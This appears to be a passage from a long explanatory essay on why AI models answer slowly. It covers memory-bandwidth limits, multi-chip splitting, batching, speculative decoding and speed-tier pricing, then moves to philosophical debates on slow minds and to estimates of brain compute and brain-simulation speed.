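An exchange can change its rules so that speed matters less, and a robot can follow an old plan while its model computes a new one. In most other cases, the model itself has to answer sooner, and how much sooner it can answer depends on which steps cause the delay.

### Where the seconds go

The wait for an answer has four main parts:

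time to answer = network and queue + reading the input + tokens written × time per token + tool calls × time per call

Erdil estimates that a message can take around 100 milliseconds to travel to a server and back. If the server is busy, the request also waits in a queue. The model can then process all the input tokens in parallel, because they are all available from the start. It stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token it generates.

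Writing is slower because the model produces tokens one at a time, and a reasoning model writes many of them before the user sees a word (*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, 2026). Chat services usually aim to deliver the first token within half a second to two seconds and later ones every 50 to 100 milliseconds (*Human-Less LLM Serving*, 2026). That pace is comfortable for a person reading along, but at 50 milliseconds each, 10,000 reasoning tokens take more than eight minutes.

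Tool calls, such as web searches or test runs, add time during which the model usually writes nothing.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each. It runs on a chip that performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second and whose memory delivers 8 terabytes (8,000 gigabytes) a second. A user sends it a 10,000-token document and a hard question:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Network and queue | 1 s |
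| Reading 10,000 tokens | 1 s |
| Writing 10,000 reasoning tokens | 125 s |
| Four tool calls of 2 seconds each | 8 s |
| Writing a 400-token answer | 5 s |
| Total | 140 s |

The times for the network, the queue and the tools are assumptions, but the other times follow from the hardware. The model takes 125 times as long to write 10,000 tokens as to read them.

### The memory limit

For each token, the model multiplies every weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. The chip can do these 200 billion operations in 0.1 milliseconds. But the weights don't fit in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits, so the chip has to fetch all 100 gigabytes from its main memory:

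time per token ≥ bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth = 100 GB ÷ 8,000 GB/s = 12.5 milliseconds

The model therefore writes at most 80 tokens a second, and the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. When the model reads a document, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed instead.

Dividing memory bandwidth by model size also gives the speed limit for other machines. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates this limit for a model of 70 billion weights, compressed to 38 gigabytes. A laptop chip with a bandwidth of 400 gigabytes a second can generate 10 or 11 tokens a second. An H100 can generate about 90, but costs twenty times as much. For a phone running a 4-gigabyte model, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a limit of about 19 tokens a second, within the range current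 phones achieve.

Data-centre chips can run well below the speed their memory bandwidth allows when they serve a single user. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured this with models of 7 to 8 billion weights. An L4, one of Nvidia's cheaper chips, used about 81% of its memory bandwidth, but an H100 used only 27%. According to the study, the shortfall comes from the time the computer's main processor takes to launch each small calculation. On a chip with faster memory, the calculations finish sooner, so the launches take up a larger share of the time.

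Long conversations also slow a model down, because it has to read the key-value cache as well as the weights for every token. In one large model that Erdil examined, the cache grows by 360 kilobytes per token, reaching 36 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens. A cache of that size would slow the example model from 80 tokens a second to 59.

### Splitting the model over several chips

If two chips each hold half the weights, they can read them in half the time. But each chip then has only part of every result, so the chips must exchange their parts before the next step can begin. A typical language model has dozens of layers, and Erdil counts four such exchanges in each. In the simpler version of Erdil's model:

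time per token = bytes of weights ÷ (chips × bandwidth) + layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1)

The first term shrinks as the number of chips grows, and the second increases. If the example model has 80 layers, the formula gives:

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | 0 ms | 80 | 125 s |
| 4 | 3.1 ms | 0.6 ms | 266 | 38 s |
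| 12 | 1.0 ms | 1.6 ms | 382 | 26 s |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 4.5 ms | 214 | 47 s |

Twelve chips are the fastest number here. They generate tokens almost five times as fast as one chip, but use two and a half times as much chip time per token. The formula overstates how much speed very large groups lose, because engineers can arrange the chips in a tree so that messages need fewer hops.

A better arrangement does not remove the fixed delay in starting each exchange. In Erdil's fuller model, this delay is 6.8 microseconds on H100s with Nvidia's standard software, and launching the calculation before each exchange takes another 4 microseconds. With 320 exchanges per token, these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds, which limits the language model to about 290 tokens a second, even with unlimited chips and infinitely fast memory. Better software, a different chip, or a language model design with fewer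 sequential steps can reduce the total delay.

By Erdil's rule of thumb, the top speed of a model that uses all its weights for every token is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so a model a hundred times larger is about ten times slower. Google's PaLM models fit this well, as the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Erdil also finds that once a model runs on its best number of chips, doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by only about 20%, because much of the remaining time is spent on communication. *Challenges and Research Directions* likewise argues that the delay between chips now matters more than how much data they can exchange per second, since the messages are small and frequent.

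### Sharing a chip between users

Once a chip has fetched a weight for one user's token, its idle circuits could use the same weight for other users' tokens. Providers therefore process many requests together, which is called batching. In the example, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.1 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, so in principle 125 users could share each reading without slowing one another down. With 250 users, the arithmetic would take 25 milliseconds, and each user would get 40 tokens a second.

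In practice, batching slows users down before the arithmetic becomes the limit, because the chip has to read a separate cache for each user. DeepSeek-V3 has an unusually compact cache, which takes up about 60 kilobytes per token. If the example model had the same cache and served 100 users with 10,000 tokens each, the caches would add 60 gigabytes to the 100 gigabytes of weights. Each token would then take 20 milliseconds, so every user would get 50 tokens a second instead of 80. But the chip would produce 5,000 tokens a second in total, and the cost per token would fall by a factor of more than 60.

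Measured savings are smaller when the baseline chip already handles several requests at once. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. Sharing a chip also slows each answer, and in Barazandeh and colleagues' test of a crowded chip, it made nearly all the reasoning answers late.

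Buying more copies of the whole system raises the number of users it can serve but does not make any copy write faster. The exception is a queue. In the simplest textbook model, with requests that arrive at random and vary randomly in length,

average wait = average length of a job × share of time busy ÷ share of time idle

If jobs take 10 seconds and the server is busy 90% of the time, the average wait to start is 90 seconds. Sending half the requests to a second server makes each busy 45% of the time and cuts the wait to about 8 seconds. Running more copies of the model can therefore greatly reduce waits at busy times, but it doesn't help a user whose requests already start immediately.

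### Reading less, or writing more per reading

A model writes faster if it reads fewer bytes for each token, for example because each weight is stored with fewer bits. Erdil estimates that halving the bits per weight usually cuts the time per token by about 20%, and by more if the model then fits on a single chip or in a single server.

Another way is to use only some of the weights. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, the experts, and sends each token through a few of them. If a token needs one expert in ten, a single user's chip reads a tenth of the expert weights. But batching undoes much of this saving, because different tokens need different experts. If the choices are random and b tokens are in the batch, the share of experts that the chip must read is

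1 − 0.9^b

If each token uses a random 10% of a sparse model's experts, the hardware must read an average of 10% of the experts from memory to process one token, 65% for ten tokens together and 96% for thirty. A sparse model can therefore be very fast for a customer who pays for nearly exclusive use of the hardware, but much slower on a crowded server.

Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one reading of the large model's weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as quickly as it would read them in a prompt. The large model accepts a token if it assigns it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to its own probability for that token divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement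 token by a rule that keeps the probabilities of the final text exactly the same as if the large model had written it alone. The method therefore doesn't reduce quality.

If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the draft has k tokens, a pass yields on average

(1 − α^k) ÷ (1 − α) tokens

With α = 0.8 and k = 5, each round produces about 3.4 tokens. If the small model takes 1 millisecond per token and the large one takes 12.5 milliseconds per pass, a round takes 17.5 milliseconds, so the pair writes 192 tokens a second, compared with 80 for the large model alone. Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for models in Meta's Llama series, and estimated that speculative decoding would double the speed of the 405-billion-weight version at about the same cost per token. The gain is smaller when the text is hard to predict, because the large model rejects more of the draft.

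Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text at once, then revise them over several passes. A model that needed 32 passes for 256 tokens would average eight tokens per pass. Whether it is faster overall depends on how many passes it needs for a good answer.

A model can also finish sooner by writing less. Halving the number of output tokens saves as much writing time as doubling the chip's speed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens than their predecessors.

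### Chips built for speed

Some companies build chips that keep the weights in fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits. According to Erdil, chips from the start-up Groq have a memory bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times that of an H100. But each chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so a 100-gigabyte model needs more than 400 of them. In data from 2024, Groq was only two to three times faster than the fastest provider using Nvidia chips, which is consistent with communication between chips, rather than reading memory, taking most of the time.

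Cerebras reduces communication between chips by making one enormous chip from a whole silicon wafer. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. At 750 tokens a second, 10,000 reasoning tokens take 13 seconds. Smaller models run faster. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* gives more than 1,000 tokens a second for that model, and SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (2025) gives about 3,000 for gpt-oss-120B.

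Ordinary graphics processing units (GPUs) can also reach such speed-ups. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that Astra runs up to eight times faster than its standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. So a commercial model's standard speed can be far below what the available hardware allows. Smaller batches probably account for part of the difference, since Ultrafast costs six times as much per token.

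### When faster writing stops helping

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a share f of the time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

In the example request, the model spends 130 of the 140 seconds writing. If it wrote eight times faster, the writing would take about 16 seconds and the whole request about 26, which is 5.3 times faster. The network, the queue, the reading and the tools would still take 10 seconds however fast the model wrote, so the request could never be more than 14 times faster. If a programming agent spends half its time waiting for tests to run, writing eight times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster.

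OpenAI expects its Ultrafast mode to let researchers who now run experiments overnight fit several rounds into a working day. That is plausible if the model's work takes up most of the night, but not if the experiments do. Some other delays are easy to reduce. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises developers whose models make many tool calls to reuse one connection instead of opening a new one for each call. Anthropic's *Fast mode* raises the writing speed of some Claude models by up to 2.5 times. It mainly shortens the writing, not the wait for the first token, so it does little for a request with a long document and a one-word answer.

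### What developers charge for speed

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds, which gives latency a market price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed these prices for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026:

| Service | Price per million output tokens | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 0.5 |
| Background, finished within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background, finished within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 |
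| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

OpenAI promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed in *Fast mode*, but may move some requests back to standard speed and price if a customer's traffic grows too quickly.

GPT-5.6 Sol's prices give a rough estimate of what it costs to save an hour. At 54 tokens a second, the model needs 5.2 hours to write a million tokens. Fast mode could cut this to 2.1 hours for an extra $20, or about $6.40 per hour saved. That is cheap if a programmer is waiting for the result, but the true cost is higher because fast mode also doubles the price of input tokens.

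Saving more time costs much more per hour. GPT-6 Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens at standard speed, $100 in Fast mode and $300 in Ultrafast. If its standard speed is also about 54 tokens a second, which is only a guess, moving from Fast to Ultrafast saves another 1.4 hours per million tokens and costs about $140 for each hour saved.

Speed has also become cheaper. *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* (The Decoder) reported that Anthropic at first charged six times the standard price for a 2.5-fold speed-up of Claude Opus 4.6. The same speed-up cost twice the standard price for Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*.

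These prices do not fit an earlier estimate of how much customers value speed. Erdil's model matched the speeds that providers offered in 2024 if a token's value to customers rose with roughly the cube of its speed. A token delivered 2.5 times as fast would then be worth almost 16 times as much, and hardly anyone would choose standard service when fast service costs only twice as much. OpenAI still sells standard and delayed service, so many of its customers presumably value speed much less. One likely reason is that many jobs now run without a person waiting.

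Customers who can wait get a discount because the provider can run their jobs when its chips would otherwise be idle. DeepInfra, another provider, takes 20% off requests that give way to urgent ones when its servers are busy, and serves them immediately when they are not. Customers get these discounts for accepting a flexible start time, and the model may write at its usual speed once the job begins. The discounts are also modest compared with the charges for speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's Ultrafast price will be six times the standard price from March 2027, while the largest discount for waiting is 50%.

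## Does a mind that is far too slow still count as intelligent?

OpenAI sells the same model at several speeds, so a customer who pays for Ultrafast gets the same intelligence sooner. Some philosophers doubt that intelligence is so independent of speed in extreme cases. They would hesitate to call a program intelligent if it needed a century for a reply that a person gives in three seconds, however good the reply.

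### The Chinese Room

The debate grew out of a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle first published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle matches the symbols by shape and follows the rules to pass out other symbols, which are good answers. In the version in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), the rule book is the program, Searle is the computer, and nobody can tell the answers from a native speaker's. Yet Searle understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program handles symbols by shape alone and shapes don't supply meanings. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rules and baskets understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do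 all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese.

A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. If Searle did these by hand in his Chinese room, at one operation a second without a break, each token would take him about 6,300 years, and a 20-token answer about 127,000 years. Philosophy Now's *Arguing with the Chinese Room* objects that the room could never approach a native speaker's speed, and that the thought experiment can't ignore this. Searle held that speed is irrelevant, since a slow thinker is still a thinker.

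### Dennett's fast and slow twins

In *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence because the environment keeps changing. In his view, a creature that can't work out what matters in time to fend for itself is not "practically intelligent", however complex it is.

Dennett's condition in effect depends only on the ratio of computing time to the time in which the problem changes. If the events that mattered to a creature unfolded a hundred times more slowly, its mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. With that slower mind, the creature would be helpless in our world.

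Dennett then imagined two machines running the same program, one a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, so in one sense they have the same capabilities, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. Slowed a million times, the expert stick-balancers' reaction would take more than two and a half days. Because of this difference, Dennett thought we may call the fast machine "literally a mind" and withhold that "honorific" from the slow one.

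This claim is weaker than it first appears. Dennett denied that speed above some critical level produces a mysterious new effect, and said that slowing down the outside world would work as well as speeding up the mind, if that made sense. He also imagined that researchers had found the right program but no computer could run it fast enough to be useful. Engineers would be bitterly disappointed, but the scientists could still claim to have uncovered "the essence of mentality". So the slow twin may have everything a theory of mind needs to explain, and lack only the ability to cope in our world. Someone who preferred to call it a slow mind would then have little to disagree with Dennett about.

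One of Dennett's examples favours the view that a very slow mind can still be intelligent. He asked whether certain patients with Parkinson's disease are demented or have normal brains that are terribly slowed down, and noted that the condition is just as crippling either way. The question makes sense only if a slow mind differs from a damaged one.

### Dennett's bet against computers

In the chapter, Dennett also defended a separate claim about real machines, which he labelled (D), that no electronic digital computer could be programmed to control the swift, intelligent activity of a normal human being. He was not convinced that (D) was true, but thought it would be foolish to bet against it.

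The argument gets more speculative as it goes on. A brain could in principle exist in two dimensions, but signals whose paths cross would have to take turns, like cars at traffic lights, so a fast brain needs three dimensions. A serial computer can compute anything that a parallel one can, but tasks such as recognising patterns would take it too long, so a fast mind also needs parallel hardware. Neither step requires living tissue. To argue that speed might require it, Dennett supposed that each neuron might use the molecules inside it to compute its response. Chips would then have to simulate those molecules using parts much larger than molecules, and might not keep up.

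The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told Dennett that neurons can't exploit the speed of their molecules. A single molecule's effect is tiny, and any time gained would be lost before the effect had spread and grown enough to change the cell's output. Dennett conceded that the molecular argument was "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn". But if he ever met a robot as quick-witted as C-3PO in *Star Wars*, he would still bet a considerable sum that an organic brain was controlling it.

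That wager looks worse than it did in 1987. Dennett cited an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a hundred thousand times more than the parallel computers of the time. A single AI chip can now exceed that rate, though the estimate for the brain may be wrong. Some voice models now reply almost as quickly as people, and Figure's robot keeps its balance while it works. But no machine yet has a person's full range of quick responses, and the strongest reasoning models still do badly in real-time games. So (D) remains open, though the evidence is moving against it.

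The argument about the twins concerns what to say about a program that runs too slowly. It doesn't depend on how the wager turns out, and it would apply even if every useful program ran fast enough.

### Understanding "fast enough"

Clark Glymour argued in *Buy and Use Thinking Things Through* (1998) that understanding means running the right program fast enough. He counted the time between input and output as part of how a person or machine behaves. A puckering of the lips that takes a year isn't a kiss, and a reply that takes a millennium isn't conversation. In the Chinese room thought experiment, Searle could never work through the program fast enough to behave like a competent speaker. Glymour therefore reasoned that Searle's failure to understand Chinese isn't evidence about a machine that can.

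The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and the computer scientist David Ferrucci proposed a repair in which a computer in the room tells Searle, in time, which symbols to hand out. He then answers as quickly as anyone and still understands no Chinese. Glymour replied that this ruins the thought experiment, because Searle was supposed to run the program himself, so that we could see a program running without understanding. If a computer runs it instead, Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show whether the computer understands it, which is the point in dispute.

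Glymour is right about that repair, but a defender of Searle can make a better one by imagining Searle himself working a trillion times faster. The 20-token answer then takes four seconds, a person still carries out every step, and he still doesn't recognise a word. The objection from slowness no longer applies, and the question is again whether the whole system understands. Slowness is a good reason to distrust our reaction to the original room, but it can't show that a faster room would understand.

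Another problem with the examples is that kisses and waves are actions whose timing is part of what we mean by the words, and understanding may not be like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a hypothetical meeting with extraterrestrials who process information a thousand times faster than we do. A three-second pause would seem as long to them as fifty minutes does to us. They might find us impossible to talk to, but that would hardly show that we don't understand our own languages. If "fast enough" meant fast enough for the other speakers, we could lose our understanding of English because quicker beings had learned it.

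Glymour's condition fits conversation much better. A system that answers after a thousand years can't converse with people, whatever it understands.

### The luminous room

*Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) compares Searle's room with a dark room in which someone waves a magnet. According to James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves. Yet the room stays dark. A critic in the 1860s could have concluded that electromagnetic waves aren't enough to make light.

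The critic would have been wrong, because the magnet moves about 10^15 times too slowly to produce visible light. Waving it once a second produces waves 300,000 kilometres long, more than three quarters of the distance to the Moon, whereas waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The room does contain waves of the same basic kind as light, but they are much too long and too weak for human eyes to see. Similarly, a room that shuffles symbols extremely slowly might contain something we would recognise as understanding if it ran at a familiar speed.

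The psychologist Steven Pinker drew this lesson about speed, but the Churchlands were challenging Searle's assumption that manipulating symbols can never produce meaning. They agreed with him that the room understands no Chinese, because they thought its program worked in the wrong way. Part of their evidence was that programs of the time took far longer than a real visual system to recognise objects, although signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain.

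The Churchlands did not think that slowness alone disqualifies a mind. Searle had imagined a gymnasium full of people acting out a network of neurons. The Churchlands calculated that a realistic version would need at least 10^14 people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought that if someone assembled it and copied the brain's pathways faithfully, the result would be a large, slow and oddly made brain, and we should presume that it could think.

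Searle replied that the two rooms differ. Physics explains how electromagnetic waves cause everything that light does, but symbols as such have no physical powers beyond triggering the next step of a program. The hardware does have other physical powers, but supporters of the view he was attacking hold that the choice of hardware doesn't matter.

The analogy shows that failing to notice understanding in a very slow system is only weak evidence that the system has none. It gives no reason to think the system has any. Physicists can detect long waves with instruments, but nobody has an instrument that detects faint understanding.

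### Slowing the whole world

If everything slowed down by the same factor, including brains, clocks, falling stones and light, nobody could detect the change, because every clock would have slowed too. People would go on talking, catching balls and solving problems as before. If so, no fixed number of operations per second can be necessary for a mind.

This rules out an absolute minimum speed for intelligence but is consistent with Dennett's view, since he accepted that only relative speed matters. Pausing the clock in an experiment comes close to slowing the world around a mind. The same model, GPT-6.1-sol, failed in Pan and colleagues' live games but did well when the clock was paused.

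It is harder to say what happens to a mind if it slows down and the world does not. Suber (1989), in *Mind and Baud Rate*, distinguished the speed at which the parts of a mind exchange information from the speed that its environment demands. Dennett's argument is about the speed the environment demands. Suber asked whether the internal speed has a minimum too, and imagined turning down the speed of a brain with a knob. The mind might dim as the knob turns, just as an inflated balloon shrinks as it cools because the pressure inside depends on how fast the air molecules move. Or it might stay "just as sharp, only slower", as Suber put it in a note added in 2000, just as a book describes the same events however slowly someone reads it.

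Theories on which the right computation is enough for consciousness imply the second answer. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) pointed out that a computation is defined as a sequence of states linked by rules, regardless of how long each state lasts. A machine could take one step every thousand years and have its parts widely scattered between steps. It would still perform the same computation, so on these theories it would have a conscious experience spread over billions of years. Maudlin found this "exceedingly odd" but saw no way to turn that oddness into a rational objection. He rejected computational theories of consciousness for another reason, so he was not claiming that such a machine would be conscious.

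Asking the machine would not reveal whether running slowly dims its experience. If it receives the same inputs and has no access to an outside clock, it passes through the same states and produces the same words at any speed. A program that reports feeling wide awake at full speed will also report it at one step per millennium, whether or not its experience has dimmed.

### Time in formal measures of intelligence

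Researchers who define intelligence with a formula have to decide whether time belongs in it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter left it out of their measure of universal intelligence (2007), which rates an agent by how much reward it can earn in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight and simple environments count most. The agent and the environment take turns, and the formula has no term for how long a turn lasts, so a machine that takes a millisecond per move gets the same score as one that takes a millennium if they make the same moves. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it exactly, even with unlimited time.

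In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an intelligence test meant to be practical. Their "anytime test" can be stopped at any point and still give an estimate of the agent's intelligence. The agent has a limited amount of real time, and the tasks become harder or easier depending on how well it does. The measure of an environment's complexity includes how long the environment takes to compute, so that the test itself doesn't become too slow.

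Suppose an environment waits for each move, a person takes three seconds per move, and the session lasts an hour. The person makes 1,200 moves, which may be enough to discover what earns a reward. The same mind slowed by a factor of 1,000 makes one move and learns almost nothing. Given 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, it makes all 1,200 moves and does as well as the person. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe meant their test to suit very slow systems as well as very fast ones, so a system that scores low after an hour could still score higher with more time.

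In this example, the slow mind only needs a longer session. Dennett was concerned with a world that keeps changing while the mind thinks, where a longer session would not help it catch a falling cup.

### Which disagreements are about words

The word "intelligent" covers both the quality of an answer and the ability to find it in time. People use "strong" just as loosely for cranes, but physics separates work from power. Two cranes that lift the same load to the same height do the same work, and the faster one has more power. Legg and Hutter's formula measures the quality of answers, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test combines quality with speed. Neither is mistaken, and which one is more useful depends on whether the task is urgent.

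Whether Dennett's slow twin deserves to be called a mind is mostly a question about which word to use. People on both sides can agree about what the machine will answer, when the answer will arrive and whether the machine could walk across a room. Observing more of its behaviour would not settle their disagreement.

Proposition (D), by contrast, is a factual claim. An electronic machine with a person's full range of quick responses would refute it. Repeated failures to build one would support it if engineers could trace those failures to the speed of molecules.

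The dispute between Searle and Dennett is also about more than words, but speed can't resolve it. Searle thought that neither twin has a mind merely because it runs the program. In letters to The New York Review of Books following an article of November 1995, he objected that *Fast Thinking* presupposes a kind of behaviourism, the assumption that whatever behaves as if it had mental states must have them. Searle also held that conscious feelings are facts that exist only for whoever has them, while Dennett argued that the idea of such an inner quality is a deep-seated mistake. If Searle is right, the machine that takes one step every thousand years either feels something or doesn't, and we couldn't tell which from its answers or its speed.

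## How much computing does a brain use, and how fast do brain simulations run?

Dennett, Brown and Erdil all used 10^15 operations a second as a rough figure for the human brain. Nobody has measured this number, and a brain doesn't add and multiply the way a chip does, so researchers estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to do the brain's work. Their estimates depend heavily on whether the computer has to simulate the brain's cells or only produce the same results.

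### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, which takes a robot vision program about 100 instructions to detect. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, so

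1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

Moravec compared this estimate with Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of about 3 × 10^12 ordinary instructions a second, a thirtieth as many. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible, but nobody knows the real fraction, so the comparison only weakly supports the estimate.

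Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting, as Carlsmith (2020) points out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though this may be far more than necessary.

Moravec also estimated the brain's memory. At one byte for each of its 10^14 synapses, a machine would need 100 terabytes to match it. Running 10^14 instructions a second, the machine could go through its whole memory in about a second. A machine a thousand times slower would take about 17 minutes but would still need 100 terabytes.

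### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith, who was working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and put most weight on a method that counts the signals passing through synapses:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 pulses a second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second

Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Computing when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 operations a second per neuron, also takes 10^13 to 10^17. Carlsmith thought learning would plausibly fit within this range, and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower or less precise, would not add much.

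The table compares this with the results of the other methods.

| Method | Operations a second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up image recognition, middle guess | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| Comparing communication with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
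| Physical limit on the brain's energy budget | at most about 7 × 10^21 |

The retina-based estimates vary widely because the brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether the two are compared by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

The image-recognition estimate starts with a neural network that needs 10^9 operations to classify a picture, or 10^10 operations per second at ten pictures per second. Carlsmith's middle guess was that matching a person would take 100 times as many operations, and that people use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain for this task. Carlsmith called these guesses "very made-up".

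The research group AI Impacts produced the communication estimate by comparing signals within the brain with messages passed within supercomputers. The energy limit is based on Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. This energy limit isn't strict, because the brain's operations may not resemble a computer's and some computations erase very few bits.

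Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, it is more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to do what the brain does, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed. Neither figure estimates the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build a bridge but not the smallest number that would work.

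### Could a gaming card be enough?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that 10^14 operations a second was a very conservative upper bound on the computing that general AI would need. That is close to the top speed of the RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card for gamers. Byrnes expected that a programmer would not have to represent every neuron, because a hundred neurons might together do a job that a chip can do with a few instructions.

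Commenters objected that the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a tiny share of the others, so a grid of the brain's connections would consist mostly of zeros. One commenter estimated that such a grid would need 10^15 entries, and that using each entry 100 times a second would take 10^17 operations a second.

The same commenter thought memory traffic would be a problem even without the zeros. If each operation needs about one byte from memory, the machine must fetch 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch about 10^12, so the job would take 100 cards. Another commenter calculated that the connections would fill 68 terabytes and take about 960 data-centre chips to store.

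These objections are strong against a machine that copies the brain synapse by synapse, but much weaker against Byrnes's proposal, which was to find a program that works without such copying. Nobody has yet written a program that does everything a brain does, so the claim that 10^14 operations would be enough is still a guess about future software.

### The hundred-step argument

A neuron needs a few milliseconds to react to its inputs and fire. If one step takes 5 milliseconds, a decision that takes half a second has room for only

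0.5 seconds ÷ 0.005 seconds = 100 steps in a row

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued in 1982 that the brain must do a huge amount of work in parallel at each step, because no ordinary program can recognise a face in a hundred instructions. At 10^15 operations a second, a half-second decision takes 5 × 10^14 operations, or five trillion for each of a hundred steps.

The figure of 100 steps is approximate. Moravec mentions that a neuron can produce 1,000 pulses a second, which would allow 500 steps. A single step can also be complicated, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of others. The limit applies only to quick decisions, since an hour of thought allows 720,000 steps.

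The same number of operations can take a machine very different amounts of time, depending on how many it can do at once. A computer that performs a billion operations a second, one after another, would need almost six days for the half-second decision. A machine with enough parallel circuits would need only the time it takes to do the hundred steps in sequence. An A100 can do a hundred large matrix multiplications in a row in about 10 milliseconds. If enough chips could share the work of each step and exchange results without much delay, the machine would decide up to fifty times faster than the brain.

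### From 50 days to 32 seconds

Whole brain emulation means simulating a particular brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human, but researchers have run networks of simulated neurons as large as a human brain to test whether computers could handle simulations of that size.

The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished a large brain simulation in October 2005. According to the account reproduced in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. *Large brain simulations* notes that this version left out plasticity, the changes in synapses that let a brain learn.

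In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons, about 2% as many as in a human brain, on Japan's K computer. According to *K computer is unleashed for largest neuronal network simulation ever* (2014), simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. Later simulations had far more neurons or represented each one in more detail. Detailed models divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, while the simplest models treat it as a single point.

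| Date | What researchers simulated | Detail of each neuron | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Network the size of a human brain, 100 billion neurons | simple | 27 processors | 4,320,000 |
| 2013 | Network of 1.73 billion neurons | simple | K computer | 2,400 |
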